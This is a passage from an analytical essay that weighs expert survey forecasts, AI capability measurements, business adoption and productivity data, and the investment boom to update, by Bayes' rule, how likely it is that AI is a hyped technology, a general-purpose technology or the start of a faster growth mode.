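The fullest evidence on that disagreement comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

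The participants first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a useful assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
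- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

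Participants then forecast US economic growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table gives the median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2050. The last column gives the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | All things considered | With rapid progress | Range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
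| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

No group's median growth forecast comes near 30%, even for twenty years after machines overtake people at most tasks. The economists' median of 3.5% is below the 4% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. They expect total factor productivity to be growing by 2.5% a year by then, up from about 1% in 2025. Even if AI caused the whole 1.5-point increase, its effect would only reach the top of band B.

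In their written explanations, the economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They compared it with electrification, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey team, some doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

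The comparison with electrification is weakest in the rapid scenario. Factory owners needed decades to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, but people still ran the factories. In the rapid scenario, machines could do much of the work of running them and help plan the rearrangement. Garfinkel thinks that ability would take AI out of the general-purpose class, but the economists in effect keep it there even when told to assume AI has it.

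Their figures also imply surprisingly little automation. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect the American economy in 2050 to be 25% larger than in their main forecast, which already includes some effect from AI. In the model with fixed proportions, AI could produce that gain by taking over an extra 20% of tasks, or about 25% after allowing for a smaller workforce. But in the rapid-progress scenario, AI can do most tasks better than people. Economists might reply that AI isn't always allowed or trusted to do the tasks it can do, which may well be true in hospitals and courts.

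They do expect AI to change work considerably. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI accounting for about half of the drop, or 10 million jobs. Care and service jobs would grow to 57% of the labour force. This resembles the model, in which people move to the tasks that machines haven't taken over.

### Capabilities or effects

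Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Once they agree on that, the economics is fairly uncontroversial. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the spread of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
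| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement between them is about what AI will do to the economy, and hardly any is about how capable it will become. The result for 2050 is similar, at 19.4% for economic effects and 0.3% for capability.

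But disagreement about capabilities could hardly have made much difference, because the economists expect even rapid progress to add little to growth. Their median growth forecast for 2030 is 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Someone who shifts 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress therefore raises their growth forecast by less than 0.3 points. For a person who thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, the same shift adds more than five points. Cunningham may therefore be right about debates that include such people, even though the survey's finding holds for economists.

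The survey has other limits. About 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed it, and those with the most extreme expectations may not be among them. The questions appeared beside charts of past growth, which may have pulled the forecasts towards past rates. Respondents who imagined rapid progress may also have pictured different things. Those who departed from the survey's description usually expected faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robots, so some of the disagreement about effects may be about robots.

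### AI that does research

AI has improved a great deal since the survey ended in February 2026, above all at the work researchers do on computers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and says the length doubles about every 3.6 months.

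In programming, the length of task AI can complete is already well beyond the slow scenario for 2030, in which AI handles half of one-day jobs. If that length kept growing at the rate METR measured, it would pass a 40-hour week early in 2027. The moderate scenario needs AI to do almost all five-day jobs, which is harder than doing half of them, and METR's longest tasks have answers that people can check. Even so, an economist who gave slow progress a 39% chance in 2025 should probably give it a much lower one now, at least for software.

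In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If we treat the 26% as tasks that AI does entirely for free, and researchers move to the rest, the bottleneck arithmetic gives 35% more research. At 90%, there would be ten times as much research as without AI. Whether the share keeps rising therefore matters more than its current level, because going from 50% to 90% would still multiply research by five.

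The mathematical results of autumn 2026 bear more directly on whether AI is a research tool like the microscope. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had tried to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

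These are discoveries, unlike the savings on existing tasks that Acemoglu's formula adds up. They also weaken the suspicion that AI can only repeat rules of thumb, since proving a famous conjecture takes more than repeating what is already known. A forecaster should therefore be more confident than Baily and colleagues were that AI can make research more productive, and so should give more weight to the growth-mode class.

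It is harder to say how much more, because mathematics and software are unusually easy subjects for AI to research. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a computer can check many of the proofs. A new drug or battery needs physical testing, which takes time however quickly AI comes up with candidates. Davidson lists physical experiments among the bottlenecks that could hold growth below 30%.

None of this evidence involves machines that lift, cook, build or look after people. In the survey, business and analytical jobs make up about a fifth of the American labour force, and care and service jobs almost half. If AI did all the business and analytical work for free but no other work, output in the fixed-proportions model would rise once, by about 25%. The economists expected the same gain by 2050 from rapid progress.

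AI research might also solve the problems that hold robots back, and the remaining tasks would then be automated too. AI models can already turn camera images into instructions for a robot's joints. But the first feedback loop also needs robots that cost little compared with the value of what they produce in a year. The METR tests, Anthropic's estimate and the new proofs are not evidence about the price of robots.

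## What the economic record since 2022 says

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there are now four years of data on what the present kind of AI has done to the economy. A forecaster can use them to change the class weights with Bayes' rule. Multiply each weight by the chance of seeing the data if that class is the right one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100% again:

new weight = old weight × likelihood ÷ sum of (old weight × likelihood) over all classes

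The likelihood is the chance of the observation given the class. Suppose two classes start with equal weight, and an observation had a 60% chance under one and a 20% chance under the other. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 0.3 and 0.1, so the new weights are 75% and 25%. Likelihoods of 6% and 2% would give the same answer, because only their ratio matters. An observation that was equally likely under every class therefore doesn't change the weights, however widely it was reported.

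### Who uses AI, and what it has changed

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then broadened the question from use in producing goods or services to use anywhere in the business, and the share jumped to about 18%. The newest figure is 25.0%, which is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

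Small movements in this series are easy to misread. In September 2025 a widely shared chart appeared to show large companies losing interest in AI, with use slipping from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart a year later. Among companies with at least 250 employees, use under the broader question had climbed from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. Anyone who had taken the 2025 dip as a sign of fading hype would have shifted their weights in the wrong direction. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. It is too early to know how that has affected the answers.

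Workers report more use than businesses do. In 2023, 21% of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally, according to figures from the polling company Gallup cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By August 2026 the share was 53%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, though only 32% used it a few times a week and 16% used it daily. Daily use is highest in technology, at 44%, and finance, at 29%.

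Most use of AI at work is shallow. In organisations that have brought in AI, 65% of employees say it has made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. Most of these organisations seem to be at the stage of the factory owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft.

Profits show the same pattern. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Of these, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Their organisations were unusual in redesigning work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines.

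Flat profits are weaker evidence that AI has failed than they seem. If every company in an industry gets the same tool, competition may force them all to pass the savings to customers as lower prices, and nobody's profits rise. The reports of personal productivity gains are also weak evidence that AI is helping, since people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and many of McKinsey's respondents were senior executives.

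Businesses say AI has barely affected employment. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked them how AI had affected their total number of employees over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% said it had made no difference, 2.3% said it had led them to add jobs and 2.0% said it had led them to cut jobs.

This record is roughly what we would expect from a general-purpose technology after four years, and it also fits the early stages of a growth-mode transition. It fits a typical hyped technology less well, because use keeps rising and exceeding businesses' own predictions. But a technology can be in every office without adding much to output, so the record doesn't rule out the hype class.

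### Output and productivity

The United States now spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of output, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate this building boom and found that it had raised output by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add to other countries' output. The total effect rises to about 0.6% when it includes the rise in share prices, which made people richer and so more willing to spend.

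A year earlier, Furman had calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without data centres and information technology, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. That figure excludes the investment but doesn't adjust for the imports that came with it. It also doesn't account for what would have happened without the investment. Interest rates would probably have been lower, for instance, and people might have built more houses. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI investment gave demand an outsized boost in 2025 but contributed less to growth once they allowed for imported hardware.

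Neither figure helps much in choosing a class, because both measure spending on building AI, and any expensive boom raises demand while it lasts. The bands depend on productivity, which Furman thinks AI has begun to raise slightly, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

American output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the year to early 2026, which is fast. But total factor productivity grew by just 0.07% after correcting for how hard companies worked their existing staff and machines, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. One year of this measure is too noisy to rule out an AI contribution of a few tenths of a point. Looking at the longer record, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity appears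 small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting gains because they think AI meets the three criteria for a general-purpose technology. The gains that have appeared are concentrated in a few AI-heavy industries, where output per worker is climbing fast while payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026).

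A rough calculation suggests why the gains are so hard to see. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for about 5.7% of work tasks. If each of those tasks saved 27% of labour costs, and labour was 57% of the cost, as in Acemoglu's formula, the total gain would be:

5.7% × 27% × 57% = 0.9%

Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.3 points a year, on the border between bands A and B. Yearly productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons. So a measured effect this small is nearly certain if AI is only a hyped technology, and very likely if it is a general-purpose one. It is harder to judge how likely it would be under the growth-mode class.

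### How the last transition looked at the start

The Industrial Revolution is the only growth-mode transition for which we have anything like national accounts, and it began very slowly. In 1992 the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published revised estimates of British growth that show a gradual take-off, whereas earlier estimates had shown a dramatic one.

| Period | Growth of British output per year |
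|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.6% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.4% |
| 1801–1831 | 1.9% |

Because the population was also growing, output per person in Britain hardly rose before 1780 and rose only about half a per cent a year in the early nineteenth century. In 1780, four years after James Watt's first commercial steam engines, total output was growing no faster than it had two generations earlier. Four years without faster growth since 2022 are therefore no reason to rule out a growth-mode transition.

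The economic data since 2022 give some reason to doubt a fast transition. A forecaster who gives the growth-mode reference class some weight in the mixture is assuming explosive growth by 2050, 28 years after ChatGPT. In 1804, 28 years after Watt's engines went on sale, British output was growing by less than 2% a year. For AI to bring growth of 30% a year in the same time, its transition would have to be much faster than Britain's, so we might expect to see some trace of it sooner.

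In the scenario Hanson sketched from his model, by contrast, a transition takes only about six years from its first faint sign in the growth figures. A transition that first showed in 2022 would therefore be complete by about 2028, and Furman's few tenths of a per cent look nothing like it. The record is strong evidence that no such transition began with ChatGPT, but it tells us almost nothing about whether one will begin in 2035, since the model implies that a transition would come with hardly any warning.

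The likelihood of small productivity gains under the growth-mode class depends on when the forecaster thinks the transition would begin. A forecaster who expects it to start at some unknown date before 2050 should use about 0.9, while one who thinks it has already started and would be visible within a few years should use 0.1 or less. A figure of 0.4 is a compromise.

### Revenue and share prices

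By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annualised revenue of $100 billion, the amount they would earn in a year at that month's rate (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario built around very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

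Growth this fast is the strongest evidence against the hype class in the economic record, because customers usually stop paying for a product they find useless. It doesn't show that investors will get their money back. Lichtenberg reports an estimate that AI-related capital spending by companies worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, about ten times what the two companies earn, although other companies also make money from AI.

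Planned spending is larger still. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that American investment in data centres and their equipment will average about 3.6% of output a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than in the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. In 2026 the five biggest American cloud and AI companies are on course for their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, so they need more money from lenders and outside investors. All of this makes a bust more likely, whichever reference class AI belongs to.

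Share prices fell in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). The Nasdaq's loss is still small compared with its 77% fall after the dot-com boom and with the gains that came before it. By Furman's count, the seven companies at the centre of the building boom had more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's release.

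Investors have suffered crashes in successful technologies, such as railways and the internet, as well as in disappointing ones. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) reports that American railway companies sold more bonds than investors wanted, that many went bankrupt, and that the panic of 1873 followed. By then railways were already transforming the American economy. Share prices went through a boom and bust around 73% of the major innovations that Sorescu and colleagues studied, so a fall at some point in AI's first four years was likely from the start. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites research which found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lower the average return. A fall of this size should therefore barely change the class weights.

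The kind of bust could matter more than whether one happens. EconoFact distinguishes a bust of dashed expectations, in which the technology does less than people hoped, from a profitability bust, in which it works but the companies selling it can't keep the gains. In the first kind, use and revenue would stall along with share prices, while in the second, use would keep growing as prices for AI services collapsed. Business use was still growing through October 2026, which doesn't fit a bust of dashed expectations.

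A larger crash would also make the next few years of data harder to interpret. Furman's simulation suggests that if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That slowdown would come from lost demand, so it would be little evidence of whether AI makes workers more productive.

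### Updating the weights

The starting weights are the ones used to illustrate the mixture: 30% for hype, 60% for general-purpose and 10% for growth mode. The next table gives a likelihood to each part of the economic record. These likelihoods are illustrative, since nobody can look them up, but the arguments above suggest roughly these sizes.

| Observation | Hyped technology | General-purpose technology | Growth-mode transition |
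|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and use grow this fast | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Little effect on national productivity after four years | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| AI shares fall by this much at some point | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All three together | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Revenue and use are in one row because they measure much the same thing, so multiplying them separately would count the same evidence twice. The row for shares doesn't affect the result because its three likelihoods are equal. The last row is the product of the others, rounded.

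Updating on the economic record gives:

- Hype: 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, which rescales to 19%.
- General-purpose: 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24, which rescales to 75%.
- Growth mode: 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, which rescales to 6%.

This evidence favors the general-purpose class. Customers are paying for AI, which counts against the hype class, and productivity has hardly moved, which counts against the growth-mode class.

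AI's research results, above all the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, point in another direction. Suppose these results had a 0.05 chance of occurring if AI is another hyped technology, 0.2 if it is an ordinary general-purpose technology, and 0.6 if it is starting a faster growth mode. Updating the new weights with these probabilities gives about 5% for hype, 76% for general-purpose technology and 19% for a faster growth mode. The growth-mode weight triples, while the general-purpose weight hardly changes.

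Given the chances worked out earlier for each band, the probability of band C rises from 10% to 19%. The median forecast moves from band A into band B, and the expected addition to yearly growth rises from 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points.

Those results depend far more on a few of the likelihoods than on the rest. The table shows the effect of changing one likelihood at a time. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

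| Likelihood changed | New value | Hype | General-purpose | Growth mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| Research results, if AI is a hyped technology | 0.05 → 0.2 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Economic record, if AI starts a growth mode | 0.2 → 0.05 | 6% | 89% | 6% |
| Economic record, if AI starts a growth mode | 0.2 → 0.47 | 4% | 61% | 36% |
| Research results, if AI is general-purpose | 0.2 → 0.6 | 2% | 91% | 8% |
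| Research results, if AI is general-purpose | 0.2 → 0.05 | 11% | 44% | 44% |

The two rows for the economic record replace the compromise value of 0.4 for small productivity gains with the extremes, 0.1 and 0.9, which moves the growth-mode weight between 6% and 36%. Varying the chance of the research results under the general-purpose class has a larger effect, moving the weight between 8% and 44%.

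People who accept that AI is a general-purpose technology can reasonably disagree about that number. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's methods to improve quickly and its economic effects to arrive slowly, so a famous proof fits their view, and they could defend 0.6 or more. Someone who defines the class by its past members would choose something closer to 0.05, because steam engines, electric motors and early computers never did the creative part of research. Economic data won't settle this for years. It would help to learn whether AI's discoveries in mathematics spread to fields such as medicine and materials, and whether they make anything cheaper to produce.

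### How forecasts of AI have fared

Another kind of evidence is how well people with different methods have predicted AI so far. In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well.

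Some of the misses were large. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026.

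Todd attributes the errors partly to how forecasters used past trends. AI's abilities had been improving faster since about 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives the same result if the older trend is the class average and ρ is 0.5. The faster trend continued, so the adjustment made the forecasts worse.

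Anyone who had extended the trend since 2024 would have done better than most forecasters, so relying on trends was not itself the mistake. The forecasters had to choose between a long record from a slower period and a short record from a faster one. This is the reference class problem again, with periods in place of technologies. The short record happened to be the better guide, though it contained only about a year of data when they had to choose.

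Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. Someone who relied on how slowly past technologies spread would have underestimated AI's abilities over these 18 months but been right about its economic effects.

Eighteen months is a short test, and it covers only one period of fast progress. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together because the same new models produce them, so a dozen forecasts that were too slow should count as closer to one error than twelve. Todd also made the predictions, scored them and chose which others to compare with them. A similar exercise in the years after Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast would have favored the pessimists.

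Other forecasters did better over part of the same period. Epoch AI compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median fell short by 20 points or more only on a test of hacking skills. So whether nearly everyone underestimated progress depends on which forecasts one counts.

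The economic predictions have faced an even weaker test. Data up to 2026 could not have disproved forecasts of main gains from AI in the late 2030s, a transition in the 2040s, or no gains at all.
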